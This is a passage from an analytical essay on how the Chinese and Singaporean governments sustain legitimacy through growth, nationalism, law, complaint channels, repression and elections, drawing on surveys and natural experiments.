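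Taisu Zhang, a legal scholar at Yale, argued in 2023 that Chinese nationalism cannot replace growth as a source of support for the government. Hindu nationalism in India draws on religion and long-held beliefs about identity. Chinese nationalism, in Zhang's view, celebrates wealth and power, partly because the Communist Party spent decades attacking Confucianism and other traditions that might have given it different content. It therefore adds to the government's support when things go well and fades when they go badly.

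Zhang's main evidence comes from 2022. At the start of that year, nationalist accounts on Chinese social media were jubilant because China had kept Covid-19 out and its economy had outperformed most others. Then the government locked down Shanghai and restricted movement in Beijing and Guangzhou. Within a few months, users were mocking official policy and swapping advice on how to emigrate, and the nationalists had gone quiet. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that August, many nationalists criticised their government for responding too timidly.

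This is good evidence that nationalism did not protect the government from blame for hardship it had plainly caused. It is weaker evidence about hardship that the government can blame on foreigners, such as the effects of American tariffs. In Guriev and Treisman's model, an incompetent ruler survives by convincing citizens that their troubles come from abroad, and patriotic schooling should make people more willing to believe this. Social media posts are also a poor sample of national opinion, particularly after censorship.

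Zhang thinks law has given the party a better substitute for growth. Since 2014 the party has made local courts less dependent on local governments for money, let people bring more kinds of cases against local governments, and given judges and local officials better legal training. Zhang calls this legality rather than the rule of law because the rules bind businesses, citizens and most officials but not the central leadership. In 2022, officials in Henan province used pandemic controls to stop depositors from protesting at failing local banks. The central government responded to the scandal by promising to govern according to law and to give officials more legal training.

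If the strategy works, it gives the party some procedural legitimacy without elections and costs less than welfare. People who expect fair treatment from a local court might keep expecting it through a recession. But courts that cannot question the central leadership cannot help people whose complaint is against a central policy, such as the lockdowns.

### Congresses, petitions and hotlines

China has several official channels for opinions and complaints. One is the system of people's congresses, which has five levels. Citizens directly elect the two lowest, the township and county congresses, and each congress above those is chosen by the one below it. The National People's Congress at the top has almost 3,000 members and meets in full for a week or two each year. The full congress has never voted down a proposal from the leadership.

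Local deputies pass on requests for roads, schools and drains, so the local party learns where services are poor. The party still controls who can become a deputy. The law lets any ten voters nominate a candidate, but in 2021 a group of fourteen people who planned to stand for district congresses in Beijing gave up after officials pressured them.

China's petition system lets anyone with a grievance write to or visit government offices set up at every level to receive complaints. In the mid-2000s these offices handled more than ten million letters and visits a year. Yu Jianrong, a Chinese sociologist, surveyed petitioners in Beijing in 2004 and found that only about two in a thousand had got their problem solved. Until 2013, the central government ranked provinces by how many of their residents came to the capital to complain. The ranking gave it a rough measure of where local officials were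 behaving badly, but it also gave those officials a reason to stop petitioners on the way, and some detained them illegally.

Most cities now also have an online "mayor's mailbox", where residents write in and a department replies, often on a public page. The best-known channel is a telephone number, 12345. Hangzhou introduced it in 1999, and in 2021 the central government told cities to merge their various service lines into it. Beijing's version, which the city reorganised in 2019, shows how it works:

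1. A resident calls to report, for example, a broken lift or unpaid wages, and the operator records the case.
2. The system sends the case directly to the neighbourhood office responsible, or to a city department or state company.
3. That office has to contact the caller and deal with the problem by a deadline.
4. The hotline then asks the caller whether the office got in touch, whether it solved the problem and whether the caller is satisfied.
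5. The city combines the answers into a score and ranks the neighbourhood offices every month, so their leaders have a strong reason to care about the result.

The party learns from this what people are unhappy about, street by street. Because the information comes from residents, local officials cannot simply hide their failures. Elections in Singapore give the ruling party a similar warning, but only once every few years and in much less detail. The ranking also improves results, since officials fix more lifts when their careers depend on it. But an office judged by satisfaction may also put its effort into persuading callers to give a good score.

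Citizens can do much less with these channels than officials can. The public cannot see the full record of complaints, so it cannot use the record to show that a city is badly run. Each caller raises a separate problem, and the authorities treat people who organise a joint campaign as a threat to order. A caller may get an official to act but cannot remove one. The authorities also accept complaints about how officials carry out a policy far more readily than objections to the policy itself.

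Since 2019 Xi has called these arrangements "whole-process people's democracy". A government white paper published in December 2021, a few days before a democracy summit hosted by the United States, argued that democracy means more than voting every few years, that it should include consultation at every stage of government, and that it should be judged by whether it solves people's problems. The party was in effect claiming legitimacy from its procedures while still asking people to judge those procedures by their results.

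Consultation can change a law. In 2023 the legislature published a draft that would have let police fine or detain people for speech or clothing that hurt the feelings of the Chinese nation. Legal scholars objected that nobody could tell what this covered, and about 99,000 people submitted comments. The next draft, in 2024, dropped the phrase. The leadership had not staked its authority on that wording, and the comments came through a channel it had opened. When the party decided in 2018 to abolish the limit on presidential terms, it did not ask for public comment, and 2,958 of the 2,964 members of the congress who voted were in favour.

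### Looking responsive

The political scientist Iza Ding has described what happens when officials receive complaints they cannot resolve. In the 2010s, when air pollution was angering the public, Ding worked for several months inside a city environmental protection bureau. The bureau was short of staff. It could inspect factories and issue small fines, but it could not close a large employer that the city's leaders wanted to protect.

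Its staff therefore worked hard to appear caring. They answered the phone at all hours, arrived quickly after a complaint, spoke politely and let residents watch them take measurements. Ding calls this performative governance, in which officials use words, gestures and visible effort to give an impression of good government. "Performative" here refers to theatrical performance, whereas the "performance" in "performance legitimacy" means delivered results.

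Ding expects officials to act this way when they are under close public scrutiny and lack the capacity to solve the problem. Officials who have the capacity respond to scrutiny by solving it. Without scrutiny, weak agencies do very little, while strong ones may still act in what they see as the public's interest.

| | High public scrutiny | Low public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Substantive: officials solve the problem | Paternalistic: officials act without being asked |
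| **Low capacity** | Performative: officials show that they care | Inert: officials do little |

Ding's work makes it harder to test whether people support a government for its results. A resident may praise the bureau for its effort and good manners even though the air is as dirty as before. Such displays can also fail. In early 2020, the public was furious after the authorities in Wuhan concealed how serious the new coronavirus was and then held an unconvincing press conference. Ding's fieldwork covers one bureau. The central government has since given environmental agencies more power and China's air has become much cleaner, so these agencies may now have less need for displays of this kind.

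### Bringing rivals in

The party co-opts people mainly by admitting them as members. Membership has doubled since 1987, to more than 99 million at the end of 2023, about one in fourteen people in the country. Most of the growth came from groups that could have led an opposition. Jiang Zemin, then party leader, announced in 2000 that the party represented advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the interests of the great majority, a formula known as the Three Represents. The following year he invited private entrepreneurs to join, which would have been unthinkable under Mao.

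The richest business people received seats in local and national legislatures, which brought them contacts and some protection from predatory officials. Big technology firms benefited when the state shut out Western competitors. In exchange, the party expected entrepreneurs to stay out of opposition politics and accept party cells in their companies. Researchers who studied them in the 1990s and 2000s found that they had little interest in democracy. This was a significant success for the party, because Huntington's theory gives the new middle class a leading role in ending dictatorships.

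Dimitrov dates the end of the party's comfortable relationship with private business to 2012, when Xi took power. The party became directly involved in running private firms and imprisoned some tycoons. Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, was a party member, but regulators still halted the company's share sale in November 2020, less than two weeks after he criticised them in a speech. The sale would have been the largest in history.

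This treatment makes sense if the party's main fear is a rich class with independent power, as in Russia in the 1990s. But it frightens the investors on whom growth depends. The party seems to have noticed this. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and a law to protect private business took effect that May, but private investment kept falling.

After 2012 the leadership decided that the Communist Party was growing too fast to maintain its standards, so it admitted fewer new members. Dimitrov notes that applications also fell, as did the number of party branches in private firms and non-governmental organisations. A more selective party may be more loyal, but it reaches fewer of the people it wants to keep from organising elsewhere.

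### Paying for order

The finance ministry's accounts show how spending on internal security has grown. Its "public security" heading covers the police, courts, prisons and paramilitary forces.

| | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Public security, billion yuan | 349 | 1,246 |
| Defence, billion yuan | 356 | 1,043 |
| Public security as a share of all government spending | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Public security as a share of GDP | 1.3% | 1.5% |

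China's spending more on internal security than on its army is weaker evidence of a frightened regime than many observers thought. Much of the money pays for ordinary policing, and security spending grew more slowly than the rest of the budget. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist, found in a 2017 article that China still spent much less per head on internal security than the United States did. The timing matters more, because the leadership was building up its police while the economy grew by more than 14 per cent in 2007 and by about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011.

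Fast growth did not prevent protest. Dimitrov reports that China had hundreds of thousands of protests a year in the 2000s, many of them over land seizures, layoffs and pollution that growth had helped to cause. Most were local, and the protesters often appealed to the central government against local officials. The national leadership could therefore take credit for prosperity while lower officials were blamed for these problems.

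Local authorities also divide cities and villages into small areas, called grids, and assign people to watch each one. By 2019 there were almost 2.5 million grids, or one for about every 560 people. Grid staff check on old people, settle quarrels between neighbours, report fire hazards and pass on intelligence about possible troublemakers. They draw on surveillance cameras and informants as well as their own visits. Officials link the system to the "Fengqiao experience", a method Mao praised in the 1960s, in which local people watched and corrected supposed class enemies without calling in the police. The same person may deliver a service and carry out surveillance in one visit, so the grids are both a form of repression and one of the results the government can use to justify itself.

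The party has always suppressed organised rivals. It broke up the China Democracy Party in the late 1990s and banned the spiritual movement Falun Gong in 1999. In 2009 a court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for helping to draft Charter 08, which called for constitutional democracy. Control has tightened since 2012. The authorities have closed many labour and legal rights groups, stopped social media accounts from publishing news that does not come from official media, and detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang. The 2020 national security law ended almost all organised opposition in Hong Kong.

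Censors remove posts, block foreign websites and tell newspapers how to cover sensitive events. Citizens know this and can still complain about many things, but news of a protest in one city rarely stays online long enough to reach another.

The protests of November 2022 tested most of these supports at once. After a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, many believed lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue. Crowds in dozens of cities held up blank sheets of paper, because any slogan would have been an offence, and a few people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. Within weeks the government abandoned most of its Covid-19 restrictions. It also detained the most prominent organisers. China's ambassador to France remarked that white is also a colour and blamed hostile foreign forces for trying to start a "colour revolution", the name for the uprisings that removed several post-communist governments.

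The government ended the lockdowns, punished the people who had asked for this and explained their behaviour in nationalist terms. Its decision to reopen shows that results mattered to it, since the lockdowns were badly damaging the economy and the public was clearly tired of them. Because the government also used coercion, it is impossible to tell from this episode whether reopening alone would have ended the protests.

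### Slower growth and new promises

Chinese leaders since Deng have used growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as their main measure of economic success, as China Leadership Monitor noted near the end of Xi's first decade in power. The government sets a growth target each March, so anyone can compare it with the official result.

| Year | Target | Official growth as first reported |
|---|---|---|
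| 2021 | over 6% | 8.1% |
| 2022 | about 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 2023 | about 5% | 5.2% |
| 2024 | about 5% | 5.0% |
| 2025 | about 5% | 5.0% |
| 2026 | 4.5% to 5% | 4.6% (January to September) |

The government missed its growth target badly in 2022 and has since lowered it twice, making it easier to meet. *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that growth fell from 5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 4.3 per cent in the second, then recovered to 4.5 per cent in the third. Zhao argued that breaking a concrete promise sets off a crisis at once. Missing the 2022 target did not, although the lockdowns that caused the miss did lead to protests.

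It is uncertain whether the government kept its promise of growth. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *China's Economy*, estimated that output grew by only 2.5 to 3.0 per cent in 2025, about half the official rate, and that the largest gap was in investment. In the same year, propaganda offices stressed the economy's resilience and called for closer "management of economic expectations". Rhodium's figure is also an estimate, and other economists have produced figures closer to the official rate. But ordinary citizens have no independent statistics office, opposition party or free newspaper to help them judge which figure is more accurate.

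People can more easily judge what affects them directly, and there the record is mixed. House prices have fallen since 2021, when the developer Evergrande began to fail, and most urban families keep the bulk of their wealth in housing. *中国发布丨国家统计局* (2026), an account of the official figures on the state news site 中国网, reports that property investment fell by a further 20.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Total fixed investment fell by 7.2 per cent and private investment by 10.4 per cent, while retail sales of goods rose by only 1 per cent. Exports made up for much of this, growing by 16.4 per cent. On the official figures, average household income still rose by 4.4 per cent after inflation.

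Falling prices were another sign of weak demand, but prices are now rising. The GDP deflator, which measures the prices of everything the economy produces, fell for twelve quarters in a row. The business newspaper Yicai reported in July 2026 that it had risen by 1.6 per cent in the second quarter. In September factory prices were 5 per cent higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise since June 2022. Consumer prices rose by 0.9 per cent, and Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) attributes about half of that to petrol. Much of the recovery therefore comes from more expensive oil and metals, which raise families' costs but not their pay, though demand from artificial intelligence firms and other new industries also contributed.

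Young people have done worst. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reports that unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who are not students reached 18.9 per cent in August 2026, compared with 3.9 per cent for people aged 30 to 59. The rate usually peaks in August, after graduation, and it had fallen to 17.2 per cent by October (钛媒体, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). August's figure equalled the highest under the current method, but an earlier method had given 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a method that excluded students. There are good technical reasons for excluding them, but the public learned from the pause that the government might withhold a bad number.

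*Does a crummy economy threaten China's social contract?* (*The Economist*, November 2026) argues that the party's search for legitimacy goes far beyond growth. Many of the party's newer claims concern technology. Officials speak of "high-quality development" and, since 2023, of "new quality productive forces", meaning advanced industries such as robotics, batteries and artificial intelligence. When the third-quarter growth figures for 2026 came out, the statistics bureau emphasised that new industries had provided more than 40 per cent of growth. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reports that high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3 per cent and output of industrial robots by 29.1 per cent. The leadership hopes these industries will take over before the old model of land sales and construction collapses, according to *The Economist Quotes Jean Oi on China's Economic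 Paradox*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

Technological success is a different kind of result from a job or a flat. It supports national pride, and everyone can see a humanoid robot on television, but relatively few people earn a living from the technology, and robots may reduce the number of factory jobs. The party is therefore relying on nationalism to win support from people who gain little from these industrial achievements, though unemployed graduates can be proud of Chinese robots and still resent having no work.

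Security is the other new claim. In 2014 Xi introduced a "comprehensive" idea of national security that covered culture, food, data and the economy as well as defence, and in his report to the 2022 party congress he called it the bedrock of national rejuvenation. Minzner (2024) argues in *China's Age of Counterreform* that regime stability has replaced revolution and growth as the leadership's main aim. A promise of security suits a government because it is very hard for citizens to check. Success means that nothing happens, and the government can present either calm or a foreign threat as proof that it was right to be vigilant.

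Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality* concludes that the security apparatus has largely prevented unrest so far, but that growing frustration could make the country harder to govern. Dimitrov argues that repression cannot sustain the party in the long run, so it will have to find new adaptations or gradually liberalise. The record of other communist states gives this forecast only limited support. The ten communist regimes that collapsed between 1989 and 1991 had lasted 48 years on average, while China's has lasted 77. The only ruling party that has governed longer is North Korea's, which has delivered very poor results and relied on ideology and extreme repression.

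## What surveys say about why citizens support the two governments

Votes, petitions and protests are indirect evidence of what people think of their rulers. Pollsters can ask citizens directly, and can do so more freely in Singapore than in China.

### Credibility and the vote in Singapore

If Singaporeans vote mainly on competence (valence voting), the People's Action Party (PAP) should do best against the opponents people least trust to govern. *Explaining Elections in Singapore* (Oliver and Ostwald, 2018) tested this on the 2011 and 2015 general elections. In most districts the PAP faced a single opponent, whose party varied by district.

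Oliver and Ostwald measured trust using surveys by the Institute of Policy Studies, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, which asks people after each election whether each party is credible. In Singapore, "credible" covers trustworthiness, competence and professional standing. After the 2015 election, 93 per cent called the PAP credible, 71 per cent the Workers' Party, 46 per cent the Singapore Democratic Party and 22 per cent the small Reform Party. For each district, they subtracted the opponent's rating from the PAP's. They used ratings from the last survey before each election, since the result might have influenced later ones.

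The PAP's share of the vote was about three percentage points higher in districts where the gap was wider by one standard deviation, a typical difference between districts. This held after Oliver and Ostwald allowed for the district's ethnic and income mix, grassroots bodies, size and boundary changes. They detected no effect from how far the opponent's policies differed from the PAP's on welfare, immigration, retirement savings and civil liberties.

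Three points is modest compared with the 6.5 to 10 points that sitting members were worth, or the roughly six that a challenger who had held elected office could win back. The estimate also rests on fewer than sixty contests across two elections. Because the model gave each opposition party its own baseline, the estimate depends on how a handful of parties' ratings changed between the two elections. With so few contests, the lack of a significant effect from new boundaries is weak evidence that redrawing the map does not matter.

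The political scientist Bridget Welsh asked a random sample of Singaporeans about their main consideration in the 2015 vote. Party leaders, the party or the candidate mattered most to 71 per cent, issues to 11 per cent, government benefits to 10 per cent and fear of voting against the government to 2 per cent. Some frightened voters would not admit their fear to a pollster, but a great many would have to be hiding it for fear to explain the vote as well as competence does.

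Oliver and Ostwald argue that the PAP taught Singaporeans to vote on results. The arrests of 1963 ended a fierce contest of ideologies, and public housing, military service and state schools then brought nearly everyone into close contact with the government. When town councils began in 1988, Lee Kuan Yew warned voters that their "personal well-being" was at stake in choosing a member of parliament. If this history is right, the party's early use of force is one reason voters give weight to results.

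Malaysia's ruling party, the United Malays National Organisation, governed a similarly capable state but campaigned on advancing the Malay majority, a promise rivals could match. It lost power in May 2018, two months before the article appeared. But a huge corruption scandal contributed to that defeat, so Malaysian voters may have been judging competence and honesty too.

### The swings of 2020 and 2025

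The PAP's vote fell in 2020, although many observers had expected the pandemic to send voters back to it. Oliver and Ostwald (2020) compared districts and found that party credibility explained the swing better than demographic factors, incumbency, group constituencies or opinions of the PAP's new leaders. Two opposition parties had become credible enough for voters to see them as a safe choice locally. Ong (2025) similarly argues in *Valence Rules* that the Workers' Party did far better than the other opposition parties in the 2025 election because voters thought it more competent.

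The Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Post-Election Survey 2025* (2025) makes it possible to follow the ratings over five elections.

| Share who agree that the party is credible | 2006 | 2011 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Action Party | 87% | 73% | 93% | 86% | 69% |
| Workers' Party | 65% | 56% | 71% | 79% | 65% |
| PAP lead over the Workers' Party (points) | 22 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 4 |
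| Progress Singapore Party | – | – | – | 60% | 34% |

The 2025 ratings are not comparable with earlier ones, because the Institute moved the survey online, explicitly offered a "neutral" answer and counted people who gave no answer. Comparing the gap between two parties within each survey is more reliable. The PAP's lead over the Workers' Party has almost disappeared, yet the PAP's national vote rose by more than four points in 2025. The decline of the Progress Singapore Party helps explain this. It came close to winning West Coast in 2020, but its rating then fell much further than the PAP's, and it lost the redrawn district by a wide margin. The PAP's overall vote therefore depends heavily on which parties oppose it.

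### Whether Singaporeans value results or the vote

The Institute surveyed 2,056 citizens in the month after the 2025 election. They rated honesty as the most important quality in a candidate, and 75 per cent called it very important, up from 63 per cent in 2020. The share who called efficiency very important rose from 44 to 54 per cent. Among election issues, 74 per cent said the cost of living was very important and 69 per cent said the same of good and efficient government. All four 2025 figures were the highest since the surveys began in 2006.

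But 80 per cent also thought checks and balances in parliament were important or very important, and 74 per cent agreed that parliament should have elected opposition members. Two in five thought it important to keep the PAP below two-thirds of the seats, the share it needs to amend the constitution. Some 39 per cent agreed that they would like the governing party to change every now and then, while 24 per cent disagreed.

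Singaporeans seem to want both results and a vote, and to use the vote mainly to keep a competent government under pressure. Brookings' *Rabbits or rebels*, on the 2015 election, reports that voters favoured a "co-driver" or "responsible" opposition, and that many people saw a party offering a different vision of the country as radical. About a quarter would vote for anyone but the PAP.

A second survey shows that satisfaction with results and votes for the PAP can move in opposite directions. Mathew, Tay and Teo (2025), in *Governance and GE 2025 Outcomes*, asked 2,872 citizens to rate the government's performance on 28 issues from one to nine. Average ratings were higher than in 2015 on 24 of them, including the cost of living (4.6, up from 4.0) and immigration (5.6, up from 4.6). Yet the PAP's vote share was about four percentage points lower than in 2015. Other things, including the independence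 anniversary, had helped the party in 2015, so satisfaction may still have won it votes in 2025, but it was evidently not the only influence on the result.

About 84 per cent of Mathew and colleagues' respondents believed the 2025 result reflected the will of the people. If the sample voted as the country did, at least half of the opposition's voters must have agreed, even though only about four in ten of them were satisfied with the outcome. This is direct evidence that the election gives the government legitimacy among people who did not vote for it. Fewer people think the contest is fair. In the Institute's survey, 84 per cent said they had felt free to vote as they wanted, but only 51 per cent thought the electoral system was fair to all parties, down from 79 per cent in 2015. Part of the fall comes from the survey's new format, in which far more people chose "neutral".

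Older people support the PAP most. Almost six in ten voters aged 50 or under reported voting for it, compared with seven in ten of those between 51 and 65 and eight in ten of those over 65. These figures leave out the 41.5 per cent of respondents who would not say how they voted, but the answers of the rest came close to the actual election result.

The oldest voters remember the poor Singapore of the 1960s, so their loyalty may be diffuse support built up by decades of growth. Age does not fully explain who wants political change, however. The Institute uses the term pluralists for respondents who most want change, based on their views on opposition and electoral reform. Between 2020 and 2025 the share of pluralists fell from 31 to 28 per cent among people in their twenties and rose from 19 to 31 per cent among those aged 55 to 64.

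### High support in China and what it means

Chinese respondents express much more confidence in their government than people in most democracies do. The Asian Barometer survey asked the same questions across fourteen countries in four waves between 2001 and 2016. In The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* (2020), Andrew Nathan, a political scientist who worked on the survey, reports that people in China and Vietnam trusted an average of between 4.4 and 5.3 of six public institutions, compared with between 2 and 2.6 in Japan and Taiwan.

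Perry's distinction between approving of leaders and believing in their right to rule applies to all such survey figures. Perry also doubts that anyone can know for certain what people believe under a regime where they cannot speak freely, and thinks only the regime's fall can definitively prove that it has lost its legitimacy.

Fear can also inflate reported support. In a 2019 study of an online survey in China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg asked some respondents only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. Support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly.

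Even if a correction of that size applied to all six institutions in both China and Vietnam, people there would still trust roughly half to three-fifths of them, compared with a third to two-fifths in Japan and Taiwan. Much of the support therefore seems to be real.

### Performance and traditional values

Nathan (2020), in *The Puzzle of Authoritarian Legitimacy*, tried to measure diffuse support by asking whether people thought their form of government could solve the country's problems and deserved their support. Citizens of authoritarian countries were more likely to say yes. The wording links deserving support to solving problems, so a yes could come from someone who believes in the system or from someone who merely thinks it works.

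Nathan then looked for factors associated with answering yes. Respondents' family finances made little difference, apparently because people credited or blamed themselves for these. They held the government responsible for the national economy. *Exploring Regime Support in Asia*, which used the second wave of the survey, found that economic perceptions matter more to regime support in authoritarian countries than in democracies.

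In Nathan's analysis, people in both kinds of country gave the most weight to effectiveness, and more to fairness than to their family's finances. Effectiveness meant fighting corruption, upholding the law and dealing with the problem the respondent considered most important. Fairness meant treating rich and poor alike, securing basic necessities and protecting freedom of speech and association. Some of this is ordinary performance, but equal treatment, lawful government and free speech concern how rulers use their power, which is closer to procedural legitimacy. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that growth alone wins people's loyalty.

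Support was also related to people's values. Nathan measured traditional social values, such as deference to authority, loyalty to the group and avoiding conflict, with nine statements that did not mention politics. In all but two of the countries, people who agreed with these statements were more likely to support whatever regime they lived under. Seven other statements measured liberal democratic values, such as judicial independence, and people who held these values were more critical of their government. People with more national pride or more trust in the media were also more supportive, though people who already like a government are probably more likely to believe its newspapers.

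According to *The Puzzle of Authoritarian Legitimacy*, people with liberal values are more likely to be alienated from authoritarian regimes than from democratic ones. In a democracy they may dislike the government but see no better system, whereas under authoritarian rule they can want a different system. Nathan finds that liberal values have spread fastest where authoritarian governments modernised fastest, and concludes that the most effective of these regimes are "gradually digging their own graves". This applies Huntington's performance dilemma to individual attitudes. Singapore, which is much richer than China, gives the forecast only mixed support. Most Singaporeans want an elected opposition, but young people there have not recently become keener on political change.

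### Being heard and being served

One study in the Chinese city of Chengdu compared the effect of good services with the effect of consultation. In 2010 the city government proposed to raise taxi fares, held a public hearing, as Chinese law requires for such prices, and then approved the increase. Pan, Chen and Jacobson (2019), in *Comparing Discursive and Performative Contributions to Legitimation of Government*, surveyed 255 residents the following year. They asked three sets of questions:

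- **Being served:** whether the city's taxis were convenient, affordable, safe and good overall.
- **Being heard:** whether residents had equal chances to speak, could raise anything they liked, and had their views fully considered.
- **Legitimacy:** whether the decision was appropriate and fair, and whether the respondent supported or would accept it.

Being heard and being served predicted legitimacy almost equally well. A rise of one standard deviation in being heard went with a rise of 0.38 standard deviations in legitimacy, and the same rise in being served went with a rise of 0.35. Adding the two to a model with background factors such as interest in local affairs raised the share of the variation in legitimacy that it explained from 22 to 55 per cent. Good service was somewhat more strongly linked to legitimacy among people who felt heard, but including this in the model raised the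 share by only two percentage points.

Respondents were on average unconvinced by the hearing. On a scale from one to seven, the mean score was 3.4 for being heard and 3.2 for the legitimacy of the decision, both below the midpoint. The respondents were not a random sample of the city, and those who did not mind the higher fare may have remembered the hearing more favourably. A taxi fare is a local matter on which the party welcomes comments, so the result may not extend to decisions by the central leadership. Still, it suggests that a Chinese city government that relied only on good services would forgo about as much public acceptance as those services earned.

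### Less faith that effort pays

For many years, economic growth gave Chinese families reason to believe they would get ahead if they worked. The sociologist Martin Whyte and colleagues tested this belief in national surveys in 2004, 2009 and 2014. Most respondents blamed poverty on a lack of ability, effort or education, even though inequality had risen steeply and some observers expected it to cause unrest. The researcher Ren Mu, quoted in *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows* (Feng, 2024), explains that people tolerated inequality as long as they expected to become better off themselves.

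The answers had changed greatly by 2023. Mazzocco and Kennedy, in *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, report these results from the same series:

| | Earlier survey | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that effort is always rewarded | 62% (2004) | 28% |
| Disagree that people are responsible for their own wealth or poverty | 25% (2004) | 48% |
| Say lack of ability is an important cause of poverty | over 60% (2014) | 31% |
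| Say lack of effort is an important cause of poverty | over 60% (2014) | 33% |

Unequal opportunity rose from fifth to first place among the explanations people gave for poverty, and an unfair economic system rose from ninth to third. In every income group, more people than before said their family's finances had got worse. *Getting Ahead in Today's China* (Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte, 2025) also reports that people expected less income growth than in the earlier surveys.

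Part of the change may come from the method. The earlier rounds interviewed about 2,500 to 3,300 people each, face to face. The three rounds of 2023 reached about 33,000 people through Alipay, a payments app, according to the South China Morning Post. People may criticise more freely on a phone than in front of an interviewer, though they may also worry that the app knows who they are. The researchers weighted every round to match the population, but weighting cannot correct for differences in how freely people answer. The 2023 surveys also came soon after the lockdowns of 2022, and the weak job and housing markets since then give little reason to expect a full recovery.

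Belief that hard work is rewarded helps a government in bad years, because people who fall behind blame themselves. When they blame the system, the same slowdown reduces support for the government more. Mazzocco and Kennedy still think unrest is unlikely, because protest is dangerous and people can withdraw by working less or leaving the country. Asia Society notes that competition for government jobs has become fiercer, and that 3.41 million people passed the first screening to take the civil service examination in 2025. It attributes this more to fear of being left outside the system than to faith in it. These applicants resemble Gerschewski's opportunists, who sustain a regime without believing in it.

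### Whether a choice of candidates cushions a slump

Inkinen and Thyen, in *Popular Support for Authoritarian Rule*, argue that elections can make up for support that an authoritarian government loses when the economy does badly. They attribute this to having several candidates and parties to choose from, which lets people feel that they really chose their representatives, and think the act of voting itself does little. They propose to test the idea by combining several decades of World Values Survey data from many countries with national figures on recession and unemployment. Their conference abstract reports no estimates, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

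By this argument, the Chinese government should have very little protection, because it offers voters almost no such choice. Singapore's government should have more, because opposition parties contested every seat in the 2020 election, held during a recession. The PAP lost votes that year, but 75 per cent of the Institute's respondents said the country had been governed well and 67 per cent thought the electoral system fair. These results fit the argument, although the government's handling of the pandemic could also explain them.

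## Experiments and economic shocks that test what each support does

The Chengdu taxi survey found that people who feel heard tend to support their government, but a survey cannot easily show which causes the other. An experiment can, because researchers choose at random who receives a message or a vote, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from that message or vote. Researchers cannot impose a recession at random, but they can make a similar comparison when a slump that starts abroad hurts some towns more than others for reasons the towns' leaders do not control. Economists call this a natural experiment. Most of these studies concern China, where thousands of local governments work under the same national institutions.

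### When exports fell

Chinese exports weakened between 2013 and 2016, and some places lost much more than others. Campante, Chor and Li (2023), in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, compared prefectures, the level of government just below the province. Strikes or bad management can also reduce exports, so comparing prefectures by their actual losses could mislead. Campante and colleagues therefore estimated each prefecture's loss from the products it had specialised in and the change in world demand for them, because a fall in world demand would have hurt a prefecture under any leader.

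Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *How China’s Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns* gives the main figures. They describe the effect of an export loss one standard deviation larger than another prefecture's, or about 841 dollars per worker:

- The number of strikes rose by 16 per cent of the median. Workers struck over unpaid wages and layoffs, above all in manufacturing.
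- Local spending on public security rose by 2 per cent and social spending by 1.7 per cent.
- The chance that the central government would move the local party secretary sideways to another post rose by 7.6 percentage points, from an average of 16.3 per cent.

Local leaders also used the phrase "maintaining social stability" more often in their annual reports. Campante and colleagues explain in ProMarket that the extra security money went to the armed police, courts and prosecutors as well as the ordinary police.

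A sideways move within three years is in practice a demotion, since the secretary misses a promotion. Among prefectures with similar export losses, secretaries were most likely to be moved where strikes had risen most. The central government seems to have made some allowance for the slump and judged its officials on how well they kept order during it. Secretaries under 57, who could still hope for promotion, did more to maintain stability than those close to the retirement age of 60.

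These results partly contradict the idea that a slump leaves a regime with less money for its supports, because the prefectures that lost most spent more on police and welfare. A Chinese prefecture can borrow or receive transfers from higher levels of government, so a regional slump need not leave it short of money as a national one might.

The study can detect only differences between prefectures. If the central government had responded to the slowdown by raising police budgets by 10 per cent everywhere, and the worst-hit prefectures had added another 2 per cent, the study would find only the 2 per cent. Its strike figures come from China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong workers' rights group that closed in 2025. The group could record only the strikes it heard about.

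### Who gets an answer

Officials might consult the public because they want to know what people need, or only because they fear trouble. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this on county government websites, most of which have a forum for residents' questions. They asked for help getting the minimum livelihood guarantee, a cash benefit for people on low incomes. They randomly sent each county either a plain request or one that also hinted that people in the same position might act together, threatened to complain to higher officials, or claimed that the writer was a loyal, long-standing party member.

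China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* gives the replies for all 2,869 counties, including 766 where Chen and colleagues could not post, which it counts as not replying.

| Message | Any reply | A reply that anyone could read | A reply with detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Hint of joint action | 31% | 23% | 19% |
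| Threat to complain to superiors | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 26% | 19% | 13% |

Researchers could post requests in 2,103 counties. Of the counties sent a plain request, 32 per cent answered. Hinting at joint action raised the response rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain raised it by 8. The 4-point increase for requests from a self-described party member could be due to chance. Officials respond to threats, but at least three-quarters of those who answered a threatening message would probably have answered the plain request.

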